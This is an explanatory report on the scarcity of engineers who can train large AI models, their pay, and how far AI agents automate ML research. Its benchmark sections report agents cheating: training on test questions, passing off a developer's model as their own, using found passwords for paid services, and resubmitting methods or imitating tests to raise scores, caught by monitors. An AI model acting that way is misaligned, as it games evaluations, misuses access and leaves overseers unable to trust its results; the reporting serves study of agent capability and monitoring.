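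Finding faults is probably the hardest part of this work to hand over to a search program. When OPT-175B's code had a bug, a search would only have found the best settings for the faulty code. Some faults improve the score. Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* lists "breaking causality" as a main reason why training runs fail. A language model should predict each word from the words before it, but a mistake in the code can let information from later words reach the prediction. The error then falls during training, although the model will have no later words to use when it writes an answer. A search program that compares only error rates would select the version with the leak. To notice the leak, a person or an AI agent able to read code has to ask why the result is so good.

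## How scarce are the people who can train large models?

Few engineers have had to work out why a months-long training run is producing results that look wrong while it is still under way, though many can run a search program. Recruiters and journalists put the number of people who can lead such runs in the hundreds, while tens of thousands publish AI research. The number of researchers is growing quickly, but most never work on a large run.

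### Using models and building them

interface's *talent in talent out*, a study by a European think tank, divides AI workers into AI-literate professionals, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. The Israeli business newspaper Globes draws a similar line between connecting an existing model to a company's data, so that it can answer customers' questions, and developing a new way to train models. Both jobs take technical skill, but a person who can do the first often cannot do the second. Even among researchers, someone who trains small models on a single machine may never have dealt with the failures that appear on ten thousand chips.

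In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence of a large, urgent AI skills gap in the United States, although employers often complain of one. CSET concluded that any shortage was probably limited to a small, highly skilled group, according to Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn't Mean There's a Skills Gap* (2021).

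### Counting researchers

The best recent count of researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). It covers people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences. The number of authors rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, or about 39 per cent a year.

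Part of that growth comes from NeurIPS accepting more papers. It accepted 2,671 in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. The average number of authors per accepted paper also rose, from 3.6 to 4.4. So the number of people who can do research at this level has probably grown more slowly than the number of authors.

Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of the 2025 authors, from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. AI coding tools helped process the histories, and people checked the results. By this count, 41 per cent of the researchers work in China, up from 27 per cent in 2022, and 34 per cent work in the United States,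 down from 46 per cent.

The sample overrepresents academics relative to people in industry. It includes only authors with detailed profiles, and academics probably have more reason to keep theirs up to date. The leading companies also publish little about how they train their best models, so some of the people who know most about large training runs may not write NeurIPS papers. The most common workplaces in 2025 were Peking University and Tsinghua University, whereas Google came first in 2022. Some of this shift may be due to a change of method, since the earlier edition traced careers through LinkedIn and personal websites, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

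Broader counts also show growth. China's AI research workforce rose from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024 (Zhang, *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, 2025). The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States (cited in 凤凰网, *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国*, 2026). But nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West (City AM, *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*).

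### Pay has risen too

Researchers' pay has risen sharply, which suggests that their growing numbers have not met demand. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 华尔街见闻 report republished by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, quotes an employee of a large company who says that an ordinary researcher now expects at least 2m yuan a year, up from 1m the year before. Doctoral interns in the most important fields earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with about 10,000 yuan a month two years ago.

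Each large company has 10 to 20 people who earn more than 10m yuan, and a few earn over 100m. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the maximum much lower, at 20m yuan ($2.78m). Ma, who wrote the Carnegie study with Yang, says that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

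A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* says that US AI salaries have risen by 35 to 45 per cent in two years. Trading firms, which use machine learning to predict markets, compete for the same people, according to The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. Some of these firms run their own data centres. The table also includes OpenAI's share awards, from a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*.

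| Group | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI researchers at large Chinese companies | 2–3m yuan a year (about $280,000–420,000) |
| Top new graduates at large Chinese companies | 5m yuan a year or more (about $700,000) |
| Sought-after AI researchers in Israel | 50,000–90,000 shekels a month, plus share options |
| Senior AI staff in the United States | $300,000–650,000 a year |
| New machine-learning PhDs at trading firms | $450,000–650,000 in the first year, at most $800,000 |
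| Average OpenAI employee in 2025 | $1.5m in shares alone |

In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered researchers signing bonuses of up to $100m to join its new superintelligence laboratory. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such pay cheap compared with the value these people create. It also reports that a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100m signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

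### Recipes

Chinese researchers use "recipe" for what a team learns by training large models. According to 36Kr, a recipe includes the size of the model, the proportions of different data, the order of the training stages, various tricks and the failures. Suppose a team runs three experiments, each costing 50m yuan, before it discovers that a certain mixture of data makes large models unstable. An engineer who remembers the result can explain it to a new employer in a minute and save that company up to 150m yuan.

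The report compares training recipes with the manufacturing knowledge of the early semiconductor industry, which companies could not fully describe in patents. Someone who has watched many training runs fail may recognise a problem from the shape of an error curve, even if they cannot write down a rule for spotting it. Hiring that person is often the quickest way to get the knowledge.

Few people have had the chance to learn how to train large models. A recruiter who goes by York told 36Kr that only about 200 people in all of China can lead large-scale pre-training. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began systematically recruiting leading researchers in 2024, its list held a few hundred names. Another recruiter, quoted by ChinaTechNews, says about a dozen Chinese companies can afford to keep doing heavy pre-training. Dividing York's 200 people among those companies gives about 17 each,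 which is close to the 10 to 20 people at each large company who earn over 10m yuan.

These estimates come from recruiters, who benefit when employers think candidates are rare. Forbes Hrvatska's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake* suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world can build frontier systems at scale. That is hard to reconcile with 200 in China alone, unless the two estimates are based on different standards. By either estimate, though, the group is well under 1 per cent of published researchers.

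Training methods spread between companies when people change jobs. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed group, which builds its models, in the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Zhou Chang, who led pre-training of models for text, images and video at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 for a package worth over 10m yuan. 36Kr gives him much of the credit for ByteDance's later success with its video model Seedance, though ByteDance also had large teams and a lot of computing power. Some candidates also describe their team's methods to competitors in job interviews.

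When an engineer changes companies, the new employer gains the training recipe, and the old one keeps it if other staff also know it. Such moves can therefore increase the number of teams able to train a good model without adding anyone to the workforce. ByteDance keeps two teams with similar abilities in its most important areas, which makes it less vulnerable to departures but leaves fewer experienced people for other companies.

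### What high pay proves

High pay may mean that few people have the skill, but employers may also be paying to learn a competitor's secrets or to avoid wasting expensive computing time. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for how long the shortage will last.

宁明亮 argues that employers set pay by the losses they hope to avoid, especially wasted computing time. A full experiment on a large model can cost 100m yuan, according to 36Kr. A researcher who earns 3m yuan a year would therefore pay for herself by preventing one failed experiment every 33 years. If the company doubles the size of its experiments, she becomes worth twice as much to it, even if her skills stay the same. Pay could fall just as quickly if companies cut their spending on data centres.

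However, the cost of failure does not explain high pay by itself. If thousands of people could prevent the failure equally well, competition for the job would push pay down to about what they could earn elsewhere, which for many AI researchers is already a lot. A new PhD who can earn $500,000 at a trading firm will probably expect a similar sum from an AI developer, even if the developer has plenty of people who can run a large cluster. So the pay of ordinary researchers shows that strong mathematical and programming ability is scarce, but it is weak evidence of whether experience of large runs is scarce.

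Chinese companies offer the best new graduates 5m yuan or more, even though new graduates have usually not led a large training run and know few of a competitor's recipes. Employers must therefore be paying them largely for ability and expected future work rather than secrets. Secrets and experience matter more for the highest offers. Someone at a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and would try to hire each of them or persuade them to leave and start their own companies. Persuading them to start companies would not directly give it any recipes, so it was also paying to weaken the competitor.

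宁明亮 cites figures from People in AI, which tracks researchers' careers, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so its research staff did not grow despite high pay. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, and its researchers had typically been there for only 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain such short service. If a group of 100 grows to 250 in a year, at least 60 per cent of its members are new, so the median length of service must be under a year even if nobody leaves. Anthropic's growth suggests that a leading developer can hire researchers quickly, although some of Anthropic's hires came from competitors.

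### Staff costs compared with computing

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of what developers spend on these people. It estimates the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments and the final training run. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, or 21 to 33 per cent excluding their company shares. The Council of Economic Advisers gave the same range for frontier developers in general, but that range is based on only these four models.

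From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of people credited rose from 25 to 284, while the cost of computing hardware rose from $4m to $90m. Staff's share of the cost stayed about the same, so spending on people rose about as fast as spending on chips. The highest share, 49 per cent for Gemini Ultra, is probably an overestimate, because Google credited 941 people and Epoch AI had to guess how much time each had spent on the model. Epoch AI also warned against applying the shares to later models.

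OpenAI's share awards give a rough estimate for 2025. About 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5m in shares that year, or $6bn in total. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $9.5bn, judging by the projection for 2026 that Barber and Denain cite. If these were the only costs, staff would account for 39 per cent, which is within the 2024 range. Leaving out salaries makes this figure too low, while including employees outside research makes it too high. The $6bn is also more than Mercor and Handshake together were selling in human data in a year, so skilled engineers probably cost OpenAI far more than annotators do.

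A resource's large share of costs doesn't show that researchers lack it most. CSET asked researchers directly in June and July 2022, according to the project's public files, *Compute Survey 2022*. CSET's 2023 report on the survey, *The Main Resource is the Human*, found that more researchers considered talent than computing power important to their projects' success. *Resource Democratization*, by Musser, Dunham and colleagues, similarly reports that among its more than 500 respondents, talent and data were greater worries than access to computing.

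The survey is weak evidence about today's frontier developers, because CSET ran it before ChatGPT's release and most AI researchers do not train large language models. Musser wrote at the time that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". According to the CSET report, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, the researchers who most wanted more computing power were also the ones who already used the most. People who train the largest models may therefore have felt the shortage of chips more than the average respondent did.

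### Can universities train more of them?

High pay probably attracts more students, as optimists expect, but a degree in machine learning doesn't include experience leading a large training run. Universities would need clusters that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to provide it, so new researchers have to learn on the job at the few companies that own such clusters.

Learning on the job could still increase the numbers fairly quickly. If each of China's dozen companies carried out two large runs a year, and each run prepared four more people to lead the next, that would add 96 people a year and double York's group of 200 in about two years. Meta trained OPT-175B with only five engineers, though they made many mistakes. Companies also hire for potential. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, OpenAI has hired researchers straight from secondary school.

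However, there may be fewer places to learn to train large models. Recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, according to ChinaTechNews, that fewer teams are still pre-training their own models and that more jobs are in applications. A growing number of graduates could then compete for fewer chances to work on a large training run. Trading firms with their own computing clusters offer another route into the field, and several Hudson River Trading employees have moved to OpenAI. But models that predict share prices may not fail in the same ways as language models.

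Employers also want different experience as clusters grow. In 2024 even people who had trained models on a thousand chips were rare in China. Liu Yu, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had used more than 4,000, so investors rushed to back him when he left to start a company. Chinese developers now look for experience with ten thousand chips. Lessons from a smaller run remain useful, but an engineer who led the largest run of 2024 may meet new kinds of failure on a cluster ten times the size.

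Governments can also slow the spread of experience. In the United States, foreign citizens earned 59 per cent of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, and the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas for skilled workers. China has adopted rules that let it stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break its export controls and endanger its industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom. Such restrictions make it harder for a developer in one country to learn from training runs in another, though they don't reduce the number of people who can train large models.

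## Are AI agents taking over the engineers' work?

The optimists' fifth claim is that AI agents will be able to diagnose and fix failed training runs, which would make developers less dependent on a few hundred experienced people. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic, and they can beat skilled people at raising a score on a fixed measure. They do much worse when they have to choose the experiment themselves and judge whether the result is meaningful.

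In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published RE-Bench, an early test of such agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems for comparing agents with human experts under time limits. A program scores each solution. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, and newer tests use larger tasks.

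### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a job that every developer of language models has to do. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 graphics chip and internet access to raise a small pre-trained model's score on a particular test as far as it could. It had to find its own data, write its own training code and choose its own settings. The benchmark paired each of four of these models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations.

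In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 set out to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It checked that the model scored zero on 20 test problems, searched for public programming examples, and wrote a training script with a filter to remove examples that matched the test. It then started a training run that would have taken nearly 15 hours, but it timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, 38 per cent of the way through. An engineer who had timed the first hundred steps would have seen the problem within minutes.

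The agent recovered by cutting the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and finding a missing file that had stopped the test from running. This got the score to 28.7 per cent, and a final run with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3 per cent. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and the chip would have cost less than $30 to rent.

The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all the combinations. The untrained models averaged 7.5 per cent, and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1 per cent. The table's last column shows how much of the gap between these two scores the agent closed on each test.

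| Test | Untrained | Best agent | Developers' version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving commands to software | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

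The science result looks better than it is. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the agent may have taught the models little more than to answer in the right format. Putting a few worked examples in an untrained model's prompt is much cheaper than training it, and gave an average of 18.1 per cent. Most of the best agent's advantage came from the test of software commands, a narrow skill. If that test is left out and the others keep their weights, the prompt scores about 19.4 per cent and the best agent about 18.9.

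The agents' limit of ten hours on one chip is a severe handicap, because developers spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training. But the agents have the advantage of a narrow target, while developers want a model that is good at many things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of software commands, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

Agents have improved quickly at this job. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9 per cent, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1 per cent two months later. The ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent. But results remain erratic. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), one agent method scored 92 per cent on software commands with one small model and 6 per cent with another, no better than before training. The method averaged 30 and 23 per cent with the two models, while the developers'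 versions averaged about 45 and 47.

Agents seem to struggle partly because they lack know-how that engineers already have. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a system that packages people's experience of training models into instructions and tools for planning, preparing data, training and testing. Agents that used it did consistently better on the same benchmark than agents with only a command line. If that holds for larger models, an engineer could write down part of a training recipe once for thousands of agents to use, though someone has to learn it first.

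Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating. The agents trained on the test questions, downloaded the developer's finished model and submitted it as their own, and used passwords they had found for paid AI services. A language model checked for the first two kinds of cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

### Many attempts at a fixed goal

Agents do best when they can measure every attempt and try again. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how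 inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster. But people and models started from the same code, and in under a year the models went from slightly below the human result to far above it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could also find new training methods. It covered ten faults of language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, making up facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five tests. The agents could see each other's scores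 and reuse each other's code.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The evaluation program combined the test results using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results), so an agent could not do well by ignoring a difficult test. A method that achieves 50 per cent on each of three tests scores 50 per cent, while one that achieves 90 per cent on two tests and zero on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

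The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents knew nothing about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve, their gains did not carry over in this way, so it mattered a great deal which tests people chose.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score while leaving the model's general abilities intact, which is common for a first attempt at training. Chen and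 colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents also had about 150 scored attempts, so their best score is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The results on the hidden tests suggest that the improvements were real, even if the winning scores exaggerate them.

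An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour the team paid. A developer could have agents try 150 ideas for roughly the price of one untested idea from a researcher. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not help them, but all the agents had read human researchers' published work.

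Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 records of agents' work, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data that imitated the tests. A monitoring program read the code before each run, but the cheating it has to catch will change as the agents improve.

An earlier experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, had a less clear result. It tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one's supervision. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had again chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

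### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a score. They used the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model normally handles. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 each for their own running costs and more money for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

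The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one author gave a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data, saw them fail in small experiments, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

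A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and a quick test of each has a 30 per cent chance of showing that it works. If the agent tests each idea once and drops those that fail, it will reject all three about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). An experienced researcher would ask whether the test was large enough before dropping an idea.

More criticism did not solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but mixed serious objections with trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the experiments.

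Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the problems are not limited to one model. A more important question is whether developers often need this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the frontier depends on it. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers enlarging something, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

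Meta's work on OPT-175B fits that description fairly well, but the engineers also had to decide what had caused a failure without being able to repeat the run. The agents were weakest at drawing conclusions from such limited evidence.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have far more evidence about real engineering work than outsiders do, but they choose what to publish and have an interest in appearing to be ahead. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements.

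By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much agents run, which could include a lot of failed or unnecessary work. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

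The better evidence that agents relieve a shortage of skilled people comes from OpenAI's internal help desks. Several teams have held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. Fewer researchers are also posting in a main support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask their questions. The experts who used to answer those questions can spend the time on other work.

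Anthropic describes a similar case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A search program cannot do this kind of diagnosis. However, companies naturally choose to publish their successes, so the case may not be typical.

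In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

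By August the company's estimate was lower still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report for that month says AI has made its research significantly faster, but the company does not yet believe AI has doubled its pace. This estimate covers the research as a whole, whereas the survey covered each person's output. People may also misjudge their own output. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's outside assessment of Anthropic's February report, cites METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

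Kirgis and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about developers' announcements. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI did not mention this work in its 81-page system card, the technical document on its models' abilities and risks.

### Why the whole job speeds up less than its parts

Even if the figures for code are accurate, research can speed up much less than programming does. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents do 60 of those hours' work ten times faster. That part now takes 6 hours, but the other 40 hours remain, so the project takes 46 hours and runs about 2.2 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

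overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that agents can speed up, and s is how many times faster they do it.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Ten times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Once agents are reasonably fast, extending them to more kinds of work helps much more than speeding them up further. If agents do 60 per cent of the work, making them instant would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5, because people's 40 hours already take up 87 per cent of the shortened project.

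The share must be measured in time, and the 80 per cent of code that Claude writes may correspond to a much smaller part of a researcher's week. If writing code used to take a third of the week, agents that wrote all the code instantly would make the research only 1.5 times as fast. Checking the agents' work also takes time. Ten extra hours of checking would lengthen the 46-hour project to 56 hours and reduce the speed-up to 1.8. That would be consistent with Anthropic's August estimate, but the company has not published the numbers needed to test this explanation.

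A researcher can start other projects while her agents run. But each project still needs 40 hours of her time, so she can finish at most 2.5 times as many.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing research the same way, and cheap labour may change that. Chen and colleagues' agents made up for weaker judgement with 150 attempts, which no human team would have had time for. This works when each attempt is short and can be scored reliably, but it uses more computing power, which may be scarce. Agents also do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic had put it off, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour.

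### Choosing, judging and reviewing

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude could take over some of these decisions. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had chosen the wrong next step. It gave models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had the session's outcome, then compared each suggestion with the person's choice. That copy rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

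People had made poor choices at all of these moments, so the models' suggestions had little to beat. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were poor and she always followed the model, its choice would be better than her own about 24 per cent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). The advice would be useful mainly if she could tell which of her decisions were poor.

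Code review is already delaying work at Anthropic because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need a full working day to review eight times as much at the same speed. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

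Research results can be harder to check than code, because a wrong conclusion may not make anything crash. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. The argument applies to work that people find hard to judge, and less to the faults in Chen and colleagues' study, for which good tests already exist. Many decisions about a large training run can be only partly tested, because a developer can measure the finished model's error but cannot afford to repeat the run to find out whether another choice would have been better.

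Agents may also make it harder to train new engineers. At Anthropic, employees usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, then move on to designing their own approach to a goal, and choose which problems to work on only at the most senior levels. Agents are best at the beginners' tasks. If companies stop giving those tasks to new staff, fewer people may gain the experience needed to supervise the agents' work.

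## Which input limits progress when all are needed?

AI agents can multiply the labour that goes into research, but a developer has a limited number of chips to test their ideas on. How much the agents speed up research therefore depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If a developer instead buys chips faster than it can hire people to use them, its progress depends on how well extra computing power can make up for a shortage of labour.

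### How well one input replaces another

Economists approach the question with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing power and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, says how much computing power matters relative to labour. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

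σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function.

Suppose a is 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1. Agents then raise L to 100 while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. If σ is 1, output rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

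| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

The two weights are equal, so the table also applies to a developer that gives the same researchers 100 times as many chips. If σ is 0.5, nearly all the money spent on the extra chips is wasted.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 limits how much adding a single input can speed up progress, but the limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold.

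The formula also treats research labour as a single input, although agents can do some research tasks and not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the tasks as complements and separates two kinds of improvement in AI. One lets agents do more work with the same computing power, and the other reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, more efficient agents help less and less until they can also take over people's tasks, much as Amdahl's law implies. The model covers only labour and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

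### Compute and skill in computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson measured the separate contributions of computing power and researchers to progress on two tasks, naming the object in an ImageNet picture and locating objects in MS COCO pictures. They collected data on 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they estimated the computing power used to train it and its improvement over the models that researchers were then using for comparison.

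Skill was harder to measure. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to turn each team's record, such as its earlier publications and citations, into a single number. The network learned to choose numbers that predicted how often other researchers would cite the new paper and how good a journal or conference would publish it. Besiroglu and colleagues then fitted this formula to 136 of the models:

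rate of progress = constant for the year × skill^γ × compute^β

Estimates of β, the exponent on computing power, ranged from 0.145 to 0.176, and estimates of γ, the exponent on the measure of skill, ranged from 0.278 to 0.298. Doubling computing power was therefore associated with 11 to 13 per cent faster progress, and doubling the measure of skill with 21 to 23 per cent faster progress.

A laboratory that allocates its money efficiently should spend a share of β/(β + γ) on computing power. That share was 29 to 44 per cent across all versions of the analysis, compared with less than 20 per cent for equipment in most American science. Researchers would get the other 56 to 71 per cent, which is more than the 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4 and similar models that went to staff. Computing power may therefore matter more for large language models than it did for these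 vision models.

The estimates of σ were close to 1, which would mean that neither input caps progress. But the method uses an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so it would not reliably detect a much lower value. Besiroglu and colleagues also counted only the final training run of each model. If teams with large models also ran more trials, the benefit of those trials is attributed to the wrong input. Citations are also an imperfect measure of skill, and papers that report their computing power may not be typical.

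Labels were also plentiful for both tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues show that if data and computing power are complements, extra computing power helps less where data is scarce. They expect people to produce the missing data for economically important problems, but their figures cannot be used to test this.

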